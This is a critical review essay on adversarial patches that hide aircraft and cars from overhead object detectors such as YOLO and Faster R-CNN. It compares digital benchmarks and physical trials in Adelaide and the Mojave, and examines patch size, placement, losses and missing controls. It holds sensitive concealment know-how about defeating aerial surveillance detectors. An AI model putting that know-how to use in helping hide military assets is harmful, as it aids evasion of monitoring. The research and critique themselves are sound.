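The TNO study attacked a YOLOv2 detector already trained on DOTA. Adhikari and colleagues cut the DOTA images into tiles, kept those that contained aircraft, and used about 2,200 tiles to optimise the patches and another 850 to test them. They optimised a separate patch for each layout.

In these tests, patch size was a fraction of the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box. A patch of size 0.2 therefore covers 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the box's area, and one of size 0.1 covers 1%. Each layout also had a random-noise control.

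| Layout | Side of patch, relative to box | Share of box area | AP with random noise | AP with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the aircraft | 0.2 | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small patch on the aircraft | 0.1 | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large patch beside the aircraft | 0.2 | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The detector's own detections on clean images, at a threshold of 0.4, again serve as the ground truth. An aircraft that scored 0.41 on the clean tile could fall below the threshold with almost any disturbance, yet it counts as much as one that scored 0.95. Some of the loss with random noise presumably comes from such borderline aircraft.

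The large patch on the aircraft worked almost completely. With the threshold set so that one detection in five is a false alarm, the detector found none of the aircraft. But a square of random colours covering the same 4% had already cut AP roughly in half, so the small patch is better evidence of what the optimised pattern adds. Noise covering 1% of the box lowered AP by only 6 points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by another 56. In one tile of parked jet fighters, the jets with small noise squares scored between 0.45 and 0.78, apart from one at 0.23. With the optimised patches they scored between 0.01 and 0.04, apart from one at 0.14.

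Adhikari and colleagues conclude that the small patch is more powerful because its margin over noise is larger (56 points against 47). But that margin cannot exceed the score left after noise is applied, which was only 52.3 points for the large patch and 94.0 for the small one. The large patch removed 89% of the remaining score, compared with 60% for the small patch. I would say the small patch achieves more for its size, but the large one has the stronger effect.

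These fractions give patches of very different physical sizes. On a fighter 15 metres long with a 10-metre wingspan, the small patch measures 1.5 by 1 metres. In an image at 30 centimetres per pixel, it is five pixels long and about three wide. On an airliner of 40 by 36 metres, the large patch measures 8 by 7.2 metres, which is about 58 sheets of A0 paper but still much smaller than a camouflage net.

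The remaining two layouts did worse, though Adhikari and colleagues show them only as curves. Two patches of side 0.075, which together cover 1.1% of the box, hid aircraft no better than one patch covering 1%. Small sheets are practical because they lie flatter on an uneven surface, but the pair probably did no better because each sheet is only four or five pixels wide on an aircraft 60 pixels long, too few to hold much of a pattern. The small patch optimised to be less colourful lowered AP far less than the colourful one.

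### One pattern, several sizes

Adhikari and colleagues also pasted the large patch at the small size without optimising it again, and AP fell 23.6 points below the noise baseline. They compared this with the 47-point drop from the same patch at its own size. The patch optimised at the small size is a better comparison, because it also covered 1% of the box. It lowered AP by 56 points against the same baseline, so the shrunken patch lost more than half of the effect only because its pattern, with rings and blotches now half as wide in pixels, was made for another scale.

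The test represents placing the same printed sheet on two aircraft, one twice as long and wide as the other, rather than a drone climbing.

Aircraft in overhead images vary in size by more than a factor of two, and Lu, Li and colleagues made this their subject. Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, rescale the patch for every aircraft during optimisation, and scale width and height separately. For a box $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, the pasted patch measures

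$$w_p = \sqrt{(w/4)^{\alpha}}, \qquad h_p = \sqrt{(h/4)^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, the patch is always a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the box, so it covers 6.25% of the box's area. With a smaller $\alpha$, the patch covers a smaller share of larger aircraft. At 1.5, for example, the patch is 14% of the width of a 40-pixel aircraft but 9% of the width of a 200-pixel one. The paper gives no value for $\alpha$, so how much of each aircraft the patches covered is unknown.

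Their loss also differs from the ones in the earlier studies. They delete every aircraft from the list of true objects and then compute the confidence part of the detector's ordinary training loss. For a candidate box with objectness $C$ that sits on an aircraft, that part is now proportional to

$$-\log(1-C)$$

The loss term for an aircraft box is 2.30 when the detector is 90% confident, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 10%. Minimising the loss lowers the scores of all confident boxes on every aircraft at once, instead of only the highest-scoring one. The loss also counts the other objects, so it rises if nearby ships or vehicles are no longer detected. The patches had little effect on the other classes, whose mean AP fell from 57.0% to 55.6% on DOTA.

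Lu and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 on DOTA, NWPU VHR-10 (800 satellite and aerial images) and RSOD (976 images with four classes of object). For comparison, they ran DPatch, which puts its patch in the top left corner of the image, and the Leuven method with the same rescaling.

| AP for aircraft, YOLOv3 | DOTA | NWPU VHR-10 | RSOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 93.1% | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| DPatch, in the corner of the image | 91.4% | 85.1% | 83.9% |
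| Leuven loss, patch on the aircraft | 65.4% | 72.7% | 78.3% |
| Lu and colleagues, patch on the aircraft | 44.9% | 64.2% | 71.8% |

Lu and colleagues' DOTA test has no random-noise control. This matters because a noise square covering 4% of the box lowered YOLOv2's score by about 48 points in the TNO test, almost exactly the fall that Lu and colleagues report. The Leuven patches followed the same scaling rule, so they should have covered as much of each aircraft, but they left AP on DOTA 20.5 points higher than Lu and colleagues' patches did. At least that much of the effect must therefore come from the pattern. The patches were also optimised and tested on images from the detectors' own training sets, with a third used for optimisation and two thirds for testing, so the detectors had probably already learned from the test images.

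An attacker would still have to print such a patch in many sizes, so scale remains an open problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* that current patches often work inconsistently across object scales, and they optimise a single patch for a continuous range of scales. Other researchers are trying to make patches smaller, as the title of *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) indicates.

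### Ten detectors, on and beside the aircraft

The TNO study and the one by Lu and colleagues each optimised patches against a single detector. Lian and colleagues attacked ten with their method, AP-PA. Seven belong to the YOLO family (YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and five sizes of YOLOv5, from "n" for nano to "x" for extra large). The others were Faster R-CNN, SSD (a one-stage detector, like YOLO) and a detector built on Swin Transformer, which relies on attention rather than convolutions to relate distant parts of an image. They trained the detectors on DOTA and optimised the patches on RSOD. Like the TNO team, they treated the detections on unpatched images as ground truth.

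For each detector, they made one patch to lie on the centre of the aircraft and another just outside it, above it in the image. The table gives white-box results, with each patch tested on the detector it was optimised against.

| Detector | Random noise on the aircraft | Patch on the aircraft | Patch beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
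| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 95.2% | 63.6% | 60.7% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.4% | 73.5% | 55.2% |
| YOLOv5l | 96.7% | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The drop in AP of up to 87.86% reported in the abstract is for YOLOv2, measured from the noise baseline (94.19 − 6.33), and is the largest in the table. Against the five YOLOv5 models, patches on the aircraft left AP between 64% and 84%. A result on YOLOv2, such as the TNO study's, is therefore weak evidence of how easily a newer detector would miss the same aircraft.

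The YOLOv5n row also gives reason to distrust the smaller differences. The patch optimised against YOLOv5n left its AP at 83.9%, while the patch optimised against YOLOv3 lowered it to 75.4%. The optimiser had full access to YOLOv5n and could have found the pattern from the YOLOv3 run, so it must have reached a poor solution. One optimisation run can evidently miss a better patch by eight points or more, and the table appears to rest on one run per cell. Gaps of a few points between two layouts, such as those for YOLOv3, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated.

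Where the gap was larger, the better position depended on the detector. A patch on the aircraft worked better against YOLOv2 and SSD, by 14 and 19 points, while a patch beside it worked better against the four other YOLOv5 models and Swin Transformer, by 11 to 45 points. The 45-point gap, for YOLOv5n, is due in large part to the failed run.

Lian and colleagues did not run a random-noise control for the patches beside the aircraft, reasoning that a patch that doesn't cover the aircraft cannot work by occluding it. In the TNO test, random squares beside the aircraft lowered AP by one point, which suggests that the missing control matters little for a single square. But in Adelaide, random strips along several sides of a car lowered its score, and nobody has measured whether the AP-PA layout is closer to the single square or to the strips in this respect.

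### How many pixels the pattern needs

Patch size can mean the area a patch covers in the image or the number of pixels in the stored grid that the program optimises, and the two are easily confused in papers. Lu and colleagues tested "different size patches", from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50, and explain the outcome partly by the area of aircraft covered. In their formula, however, the size of the pasted patch depends only on the aircraft, so a 10-by-10 patch and a 50-by-50 patch cover the same area on a given aircraft, and the test compares only grid sizes.

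On DOTA, AP fell from 62.3% with a 10 by 10 grid to 54.8% with 20 by 20 and 44.9% with 30 by 30, then rose to 47.7% with 40 by 40 and 49.0% with 50 by 50. The coarsest patches were nearly a single colour. Lu and colleagues attribute the later rise to noise-like pixels that appear in the larger grids while the overall shape stays the same. This fits Woo and Lee's smoothness experiments. The AP values for the three largest grids are within about four points of each other, so the optimum at 30 by 30 may not be real.

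Lian and colleagues compared grids of 50 by 50 and 150 by 150 on all ten detectors, for patches placed on the aircraft. In the white-box tests, the smaller grid was better against YOLOv2 (6.3%, versus 18.7% with the larger grid), Swin Transformer (73.6% versus 86.5%) and two of the YOLOv5 models. The larger grid was better against SSD (13.5%, versus 25.1% with the smaller grid), Faster R-CNN and two other YOLOv5 models. YOLOv3 and YOLOv5l gave the same result with both. Neither grid was better overall, and gaps of about 12 points in opposite directions look more like chance variation between single runs than a property of the detectors. Lian and colleagues chose the smaller grid because they expected a simpler pattern to lose less when printed and photographed.

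### Why the results for patches beside aircraft disagree

With a patch beside the aircraft, YOLOv2 had an AP of 83.3% in the TNO study but 20.7% with the same kind of layout in the AP-PA benchmark, a gap of more than 60 points. Both studies nevertheless found that a patch works better against YOLOv2 on the aircraft than beside it. That finding does not carry over to most of the newer detectors.

The detector is an unlikely cause, because both groups refer to the same public code for YOLOv2 on DOTA. Adhikari and colleagues used it with pretrained weights, whereas Lian and colleagues trained their own, so the two studies used the same network but possibly different weights.

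The loss is a more plausible explanation, since the TNO team minimised the maximum objectness and Lian and colleagues the mean, but the indirect evidence is against it. Lian and colleagues compared their method with the Leuven one, which also uses the maximum, for patches on the aircraft. The mean did better against eight of the ten detectors, but by only two to four points in six of those cases. Against YOLOv2, the figures were 6.3% and 9.6%. To explain the results, the loss would have to make a difference of sixty points beside the aircraft, compared with about three on it. That is possible, but no test compares the two losses beside the aircraft. In tests on cars, Woo and Lee minimised the maximum, as the TNO team did, and still cut objectness by 67% with strips only at the sides of the car, and by more with strips around it.

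Area and distance are harder to rule out. The TNO patch covered 4% of the box, but the AP-PA paper reports neither its area ratio nor its distance ratio. The noise squares allow a rough guess about area. The AP-PA noise squares left AP at 94.2% on YOLOv2, close to the 94.0% that the TNO team measured with squares covering 1% of the box and far from the 52.3% at 4%. If the AP-PA patches also covered about 1%, their size cannot explain why they did better. This guess assumes that noise affects detection of both sets of aircraft similarly and that AP-PA used the same area ratio beside the aircraft as on it. If the AP-PA patch sat closer to the aircraft than in the TNO layout, or overlapped the box, its position could account for much of the gap.

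The images also differ. The TNO team tested on DOTA, while Lian and colleagues optimised, and apparently tested, on RSOD, whose aircraft pictures contain no other labelled objects. Both groups pasted a patch for every aircraft. On a crowded apron, an aircraft's score can then depend on its neighbours' patches as well as its own. If a detector's window is 171 pixels wide and the aircraft stand 50 pixels apart, several patches fall inside it. Woo and Lee warn that such interference between patches in their own tests makes the effect of one layout hard to isolate. Crowding could therefore change the results for patches beside aircraft a good deal, and the figures from both studies describe a whole airfield fitted with patches. A single patched aircraft among unpatched ones might be hidden less well.

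None of the studies varied the loss while keeping the images, area and distance fixed, which would be necessary to decide between these explanations.

Apart from the car tests, all of these comparisons concern aircraft. Adhikari and colleagues list both planes and buildings as large assets that are difficult to conceal with nets, but none of the studies discussed here tested a patch on the roof of a building.

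### Patches that replace the background

If a patch beside the aircraft works better the closer it lies, the natural next step is to put it under the aircraft. *CBA*, from the same group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an as AP-PA, uses a square patch meant to lie under the real aircraft. The patch has an aircraft-shaped cut-out, with its outline taken from a photograph of a model aircraft on a black backdrop. It covers none of the aircraft and needs no more ground than the aircraft already takes up.

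The digital test does not reproduce this arrangement, because an aircraft in DOTA or RSOD rarely fits the outline. Both training and the digital test instead place the square beside the aircraft, with the picture of the model still in the middle, so the area the picture covers is wasted. The square did worse than a plain AP-PA patch beside the aircraft against eight of the ten detectors. It left AP at 62.6% on YOLOv2, where the plain patch left 20.7%, and at 75.4% on YOLOv3, where the plain patch left 64.5%. It did slightly better than the plain patch on Faster R-CNN (28.8% versus 30.3%) and SSD (39.7% versus 44.6%).

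*CBA* claims the best performance "for quite a few cases" among the methods compared. In the white-box digital tests, it performs best only on Faster R-CNN, and by less than two points. The scoring may even overstate the method's effect. The pictured model aircraft is not on the list of true aircraft, so detecting it presumably counts as a false alarm, which lowers AP without hiding anything. The main evidence for the method comes from printed patches around scale models, where the aircraft did stand inside the outline and the scores fell much further.

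### How the surroundings change an aircraft's score

A detector computes an objectness score in two steps. The last layer adds up many weighted features from the area around a candidate box to a single number $z$, and a logistic function turns that number into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{objectness} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An aircraft with a score of 0.90 has a logit $z$ of 2.2. Suppose a patch on the tarmac beside it produces features that the last layer weights negatively, adding −2.6 to $z$. Then $z$ becomes −0.4 and the score falls to 0.40, below a threshold of 0.5, although every pixel of the aircraft is unchanged. An aircraft that started at 0.99, with a $z$ of 4.6, would still score 0.88 after the same change. Patches beside the target should therefore hide low-confidence detections first, and the wide variation in results between detectors may partly reflect how confident each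 was without the patch.

A patch has less effect on the detection of a target the farther it is from that target. The detector computes each feature from a window of pixels through stacked layers of small filters, and a pixel in the middle of the window reaches the output by more routes than a pixel at its edge. With two layers of 3 by 3 filters, the window is 5 by 5 pixels, and the centre pixel reaches the output by nine routes and a corner pixel by one. The difference is much greater with dozens of layers. This agrees with the result for DPatch, which was placed in the corner of the image and lowered YOLOv3's score on DOTA by less than two points, and with the observation in *CBA* that patches closer to the target work better.

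Researchers have also looked for the influence of the surroundings in heat maps. They use a method called Grad-CAM, which takes the grids of features in a late layer of the network and computes how fast the score $y$ would change with each value in them. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the value at position $(i,j)$ in grid $k$, and $Z$ for the number of positions, the weight of each grid is the average

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

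Grad-CAM adds up the grids with these weights and enlarges the sum to the size of the image, so bright areas mark the places that raised the score. It was made for classifiers, which give one score per image. Lu and colleagues adapted it to detectors by taking, for each class, the box with the highest class probability.

Two groups interpret heat maps of detector attention differently. In the maps of Lu and colleagues, a clean image is bright on the aircraft, and adding a patch moves the brightness elsewhere or dims it in place. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report that detectors also respond to the area around the aircraft, which is why they put the pattern there. The maps are weak evidence for either interpretation. In the coarsest grids of a YOLO detector, one value covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is most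 of a 40-pixel aircraft, and enlarging the grid spreads that value outward. The area around an aircraft would therefore look bright even if the detector used only the aircraft.

The TNO noise test is more informative. Random squares on the ground beside an aircraft lowered YOLOv2's AP by only one point, though they should have caused many missed detections if the detector relied on that ground to recognise the aircraft. The optimised patch in the same place lowered AP by 16 points more. So the detector seems to hardly need the surroundings, but an optimised pattern placed there can still lower the score.

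## Printed patches photographed from drones and buildings

Every result in the previous section came from patches pasted into image files. Printing shifts a patch's colours, the sun and the camera shift them again, and the sheet never sits on a real roof or road exactly as it did in the file. Du and colleagues tested printed patches on full-size cars in Adelaide and measured large falls in the detector's scores. A team at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, tried printed patches on a Jeep in the Mojave Desert and saw no effect in any frame.

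### The Adelaide trial

Du and colleagues filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 metres. They first photographed each site and optimised a separate patch on those photographs. Then they filmed three of their own cars, one grey, one white and one blue, with the printed patches in place. These conditions strongly favoured the attack, because each patch was optimised on pictures of the same place from the same height, using the weights of the detector it was later tested against.

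The ON patch was a single A0 sheet, about one square metre, on the car's roof. The OFF patch consisted of three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car in the shape of the Greek letter Π. The strips used nearly twice as much paper as the sheet. Du and colleagues tested them only on the street because the vehicles in the car park stood too close together.

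When the patches were applied digitally, the strips lowered the objectness scores of cars on the street by 81.4% on average (an AORR of 0.814), compared with 71.2% for the roof sheet. The roof sheet did better once the patches were printed. The table gives the objectness score ratio (OSR), the share of its average score that a car kept with the printed patch in place.

| Side street, filmed from 40 metres | Grey car | White car |
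|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof, parked in the sun | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| Sheet on the roof, parked in the shade | 0.255 | 0.197 |
| Sheet on the roof, driving | 0.343 | 0.286 |
| Strips around the car, parked in the sun | 0.429 | 0.748 |

In the sun, both cars kept far more of their score with the strips than with the sheet. In the car park, with roof sheets only, the blue car kept 0.208 of its score, the grey car 0.509 and the white car 0.746. Du and colleagues give the range of reductions as 25% to 85%, but the largest reduction in their table is 80%.

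Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lost their lead because a sheet on the roof moves with the car and stays visible, while strips on the road must be placed exactly and can be hidden. When strips are pasted in digitally, the program draws them over the photograph, so the car never covers them. A real car seen at an angle hides the ground on its far side. At 30 degrees from the vertical, a car 1.5 metres tall hides almost 90 centimetres of road, more than four times the width of a 20-centimetre strip. Du and colleagues give no viewing angle for the tenth-floor camera, so this explanation remains a guess. A simpler possibility is that a camera resolves a strip that narrow worse than a sheet 84 centimetres wide.

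The digital tests also ranked the two sites in the wrong order. Pasted roof sheets had lowered scores by 87.8% in the car park and 71.2% on the street, but in the video the grey and white cars both kept at least twice as much of their score in the car park as on the street. This may be because the drone filmed the car park from a greater height than the building used to film the street. Neighbouring patches may also have added to the digital effect, as in the aircraft tests, because the digital test pasted a patch onto every car the detector had found, whereas in the video only the team's own cars carried one.

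The sample is smaller than the frame counts suggest. At 25 frames per second, Du and colleagues recorded about three minutes of the street with patches (4,699 frames) and about 21 seconds without (526 frames). Those 21 seconds are the baseline for all eight averages in the table. Successive frames of a parked car are also nearly identical, so the trial amounts to eleven set-ups and three cars rather than thousands of independent observations.

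### How often the detector missed the cars

Du and colleagues plotted how often the detector still found the cars (the normalised detection rate) against the threshold, but only for roof sheets. They give no numerical rates with the curves and conclude from them only that the attack worked better on some cars than on others.

The averages do set limits, however. Let $m$ be a car's mean score in the video with the patch, $\tau$ the detection threshold and $q$ the share of frames in which the car scores at least $\tau$. Since no score can be below 0 or above 1,

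$$\frac{m-\tau}{1-\tau}\ \le\ q\ \le\ \frac{m}{\tau}$$

The share is largest when every frame with a detection scores exactly $\tau$ and the others score 0. It is smallest when every frame with a detection scores 1 and the others score just below $\tau$.

The patch reduced the score of the white car in the shade to 0.197 of its original value, so its mean score with the patch was at most 0.197. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector therefore found the car in at most 39% of frames. The upper limit is 50% for the grey car parked in the sun and 69% for the grey car while driving. The true shares may be much lower.

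For the weaker results, the scores imply a minimum detection rate instead. In example photographs from both sites, cars without patches score just above 0.9. If the white car in the car park averaged 0.9 without its sheet, it averaged 0.67 with the sheet, and the detector must have found it in at least 34% of frames, or eight or nine times per second of video. The same calculation gives at least 35% for the white car with strips around it. Those two patches lowered the score by a quarter but left the car easy to find.

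### The missing printed control

Du and colleagues printed only optimised patches and tested random patterns only in image files. The nearest control is therefore the share of its score that a car kept when a random pattern was pasted onto its image. The first two columns of numbers below are one minus the AORR, and the last is the OSR. The two measures average in slightly different ways but are close enough for a rough comparison.

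| Share of the score left | Random pattern, pasted | Optimised patch, pasted | Optimised patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, sheet on the roof | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Street, strips around the car | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, sheet on the roof | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

The roof sheets on the street seem to have worked. They left a third of the score or less, about what was expected from the digital test, while a random pattern left 71%. In the car park, however, the three printed sheets left 49% on average, the same as random patterns in the image files. Only the blue car's score fell clearly below that, and Du and colleagues note that it was visibly lower than the others' even without a patch. The white car with strips around it kept 75% of its score, compared with the 78% expected with a random pattern.

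The evidence that a printed optimised pattern had an effect that an arbitrary sheet would not comes from the side street, and mostly from the roof. Filming a random sheet of the same size on the same cars on the same day would have shown how much of the effect was due to the pattern.

### Repeats on the same street

Woo and Lee later repeated the digital half of the trial with the same type of YOLOv3 detector and images of the same street. Their roof sheet lowered scores by 72.6% and their three strips by 85.5%, both within about four points of the Adelaide figures. Their results for random patterns were within two points. They also tested a layout with two strips, one on each side of the car, and reported mAP, which was 56.2% on the clean images.

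| Pasted patch | Score reduction (AORR), optimised | Score reduction, random | mAP, optimised | mAP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Two strips at the sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

In image files, the three strips lower the detector's scores more than the roof sheet does, but the roof sheet is better by 1.5 points of mAP. Which patch was better before printing therefore depends partly on the measure, and the reversal after printing is a little less dramatic than the AORR figures suggest.

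The results for random patterns are more troubling. A random sheet on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, or 72% of the 50 points that the optimised sheet took off. Random patterns account for 59% of the effect for the three strips, and for less than half only for the two side strips. These results mostly conflict with Woo and Lee's explanation that the fall in mAP came mainly from the optimised patterns. The detector seems to have scored cars on this street only slightly higher than its false alarms, so a modest loss of score from any covering was enough to mix the two in the ranking.

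The physical half of Woo and Lee's paper adds no evidence beyond that of Du and colleagues, so the two papers should count as one in any tally of trials. Woo and Lee describe filming three cars from 40 and 60 metres, but the caption of their results table cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven OSR values are identical in the two papers. Their frame totals, 5,225 and 2,126, are sums of the Adelaide totals with and without patches.

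For *ARMOR*, a paper about defending detectors, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) also trained YOLOv3 on COWC and fixed printed patches to car roofs in the Adelaide side-street set-up. The undefended detector gave cars an average score of 0.83 on clean images and 0.01 with the printed patch. By the limit above, it could have found the patched cars at most 3% of the time. With motion blur, the average was 0.11, so it could have found them at most 23% of the time.

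This result is stronger than any in Du and colleagues' table, and stronger than in Wang and colleagues' own digital test, where the same kind of patch left an average of 0.14. It is odd for a patch to work better when printed, and the baseline may be part of the explanation. The clean scores in Wang and colleagues' physical test match those in their digital test to two decimal places for all three detectors they compare, so they presumably come from the 63 test photographs and all the cars in them. If so, the physical test compares a few patched cars with many other cars, rather than the same car with and without its printed sheet.

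Wang and colleagues also tried the printed patch on a detector they had fine-tuned on 780 labelled photographs of the street. The scores averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some must have been above 0.7, which means the detector found the car at least part of the time. Du and colleagues attacked a detector that had never trained on their test street, which may explain some of their success. An operator who watches one street for months could collect and label pictures of it to train a detector.

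### The Mojave trial

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reports the RAND trial. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, among cabins, a garage and Joshua trees, and hired a drone photographer to film it. He shot 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), though in some the drone climbed, descended or swooped toward the Jeep. Bright sun caused glare, and the Jeep raised dust and sometimes passed under trees.

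The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. All four were trained on everyday photographs, and three were then fine-tuned on overhead images, each from a different dataset (xView, COWC or OATML). OATML is a RAND collection of pictures of a military truck that the same operator had filmed in the California desert. None of the detectors were trained on images of the test property. The team considered this realistic because people often run a lightly adapted detector in conditions it was not trained for.

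The patches use Lee and Kolter's method, which maximises the detector's training loss. The method worked when the patches were added to images digitally, but mostly by creating false alarms. The table gives mAP and, after the slash, recall averaged over several overlap thresholds.

| mAP / average recall | No patch | Random pattern, 160 pixels | Optimised, 160 pixels | Random pattern, 320 pixels | Optimised, 320 pixels |
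|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on xView | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Trained on COWC | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Trained on OATML | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

With the OATML detector, the large patch lowered mAP from 0.71 to 0.02 but recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found nearly as many trucks as before, but it also drew confident boxes where there were none, which sharply reduced precision. With the COWC detector, a patch of the same size removed nearly all the car detections, though perhaps partly because other boxes crowded them out, since the scoring rules count at most 100 boxes per image. So even if the patch had worked as well on paper as it did digitally, it might not have hidden the Jeep from every detector. The RAND team wrote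 that fixing such a patch to a vehicle makes no sense if the aim is to hide it, but they put it on the Jeep so they could film the patch against many backgrounds.

The main prints were two squares of matte paper four feet (1.2 metres) on a side. The team also tried an A5 sheet of office paper and prints of two by three feet, on paper and on fabric. They fixed patches to the Jeep, laid others on the ground along its route, and ran all four detectors on the footage. They call the printed attacks "entirely ineffective" and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The detectors still found the Jeep, usually labelling it a truck or a haul truck, and drew no false boxes on the paper.

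The team checked whether a fault in making the patches had caused this complete failure. They photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, and the detectors drew many false boxes on the paper but none on a photograph of a white wall. They also pasted a patch digitally into a desert image, and it worked. The printed pattern was therefore intact, and the desert setting had not caused the failure. But when they attached several patches to the Jeep and photographed it with a phone, the detector drew no false boxes on the patches.

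Their preferred explanation is scale. A patch 160 pixels wide in an xView image, at 30 centimetres per pixel, represents a square 48 metres on a side. The printed square was about 40 times smaller. In a digital test, resizing the patch or the image to 89.5% of its original size cancelled the effect entirely. The team used the random transformations of Lee and Kolter's method for only one patch, which they resized at random between half and twice its size, and it did no better. That range is narrow next to a factor of 40, so training presumably never included the patch at anything close to its size in the drone footage.

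### Why one trial worked and the other did not

| | Adelaide | Mojave |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | three cars | one Jeep |
| Camera | building at 40 m, drone at 60 m | drone, mostly at 122 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 trained on COWC | four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Images used to optimise the patch | photographs of the test site | collections of overhead images from elsewhere |
| What the optimiser did | lowered the highest objectness score | raised the whole training loss |
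| Size of the patch during optimisation | close to its printed size, varied at random | about 40 times its printed width for the smaller xView patch on 1.2 m paper; varied for that patch only |
| Prints | roof sheet of 1.19 × 0.84 m, strips of 3.2 × 0.2 m | squares of 1.2 m, and smaller |
| How the team judged the result | average scores over all frames | looking for frames in which the patch worked |
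| Result | scores 25% to 80% lower | no such frame |

The two trials differ in nearly every respect, so the outcome can't be attributed to any single difference. Paper size is the least likely explanation, since the RAND square was larger than the Adelaide roof sheet. Altitude alone is also unlikely, because the patches on the Jeep failed even in a phone picture taken from nearby. Detector family seems doubtful too, since patches on aircraft hurt Faster R-CNN more than YOLOv3 in the digital benchmark by Lian and colleagues.

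Three differences in how the teams made their patches remain, and the data cannot separate their effects. Du and colleagues optimised for hiding, at the right size, on pictures of the test site. RAND did none of the three, and the lack of any one could make a patch fail. RAND's resizing experiment shows that size mattered in image files, but the team never printed a patch optimised at its printed size. Nobody in Adelaide filmed the street patch in the car park, or the car park patch in the street, which would have shown how much the photographs of the site contributed. Without that test, the Adelaide result is established only for an attacker who has pictures of the spot taken from the height of the camera that will search it.

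Some of the disagreement may come from how the teams judged their patches. RAND scored the printed patches by looking at the boxes, and the team acknowledges that some of its evaluations were qualitative. If a patch had lowered the Jeep's score from 0.90 to 0.67, the box would have remained and the team would have recorded a failure. Du and colleagues count a fall of that size, for the white car in the Adelaide car park, among their successes. The measures don't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the sheets on the street left cars with scores of 0.3 or lower, and falls of that size would have removed boxes in the Mojave too.

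*Empirical Evaluation* concludes that patches are not a major security threat to overhead detectors for now, while Du and colleagues call them a realistic threat. Both conclusions go beyond what the trials showed. RAND's detectors were weak. The xView version had an mAP of 0.05, while the organisers of the xView competition had reached about 0.22. The RAND team tried one attack method and suspects, but has not shown, that more resources would not help. Its more durable objection is that an adversarial patch should have to beat ordinary camouflage or a decoy before it is considered a serious threat. Neither trial compared a patch with a tarpaulin.

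### Trials with scale models

Permission to fly, cars and a site are expensive, so several teams have photographed printed patches on models instead. The geometry allows it. With $L$ for the length of an object, $d$ for its distance from the camera and $f$ for the focal length in pixels, the object spans

$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{f\,L}{d}$$

pixels in the picture. A model at one fiftieth of the size, photographed from one fiftieth of the distance, therefore covers as many pixels as the real vehicle. A 9-centimetre toy car at 1.2 metres looks as large as a 4.5-metre car at 60 metres. Haze and the movement of a flying camera drop out of the test, and a printer's dots do not shrink with the car.

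Lian and colleagues ran two tests on their aircraft patches. They first photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in public aerial images. This captures the colour errors of the printer and camera, but the lighting on the patch comes from the room or yard where they photographed it instead of the airfield. The detector's confidence fell for the aircraft they show, in the best case from 1.00 to nothing. They then photographed model aircraft with printed patches from various angles and distances and report strong effects for "most targets". They give only examples for both tests, with no count of attempts and no random sheet for comparison, so the results show that a printed patch can work on a model aircraft but not how often.

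*CBA* tested its background patch in the same way, with a model aircraft standing inside the printed square. The cut-out follows the model's outline, so an attacker would need a new patch for each type of aircraft to get the same fit.

The most careful scale-model trial so far was the one that produced a null result. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) photographed die-cast vehicles with and without printed decals from a fixed camera position, so that light, angle and exposure were the same in both pictures of each vehicle. The Adelaide and RAND trials had no such pairs. The team had reassembled its printed frame of reference markers incorrectly, so it had to use the toy's known length to calculate the camera's distance, by rearranging the formula above.

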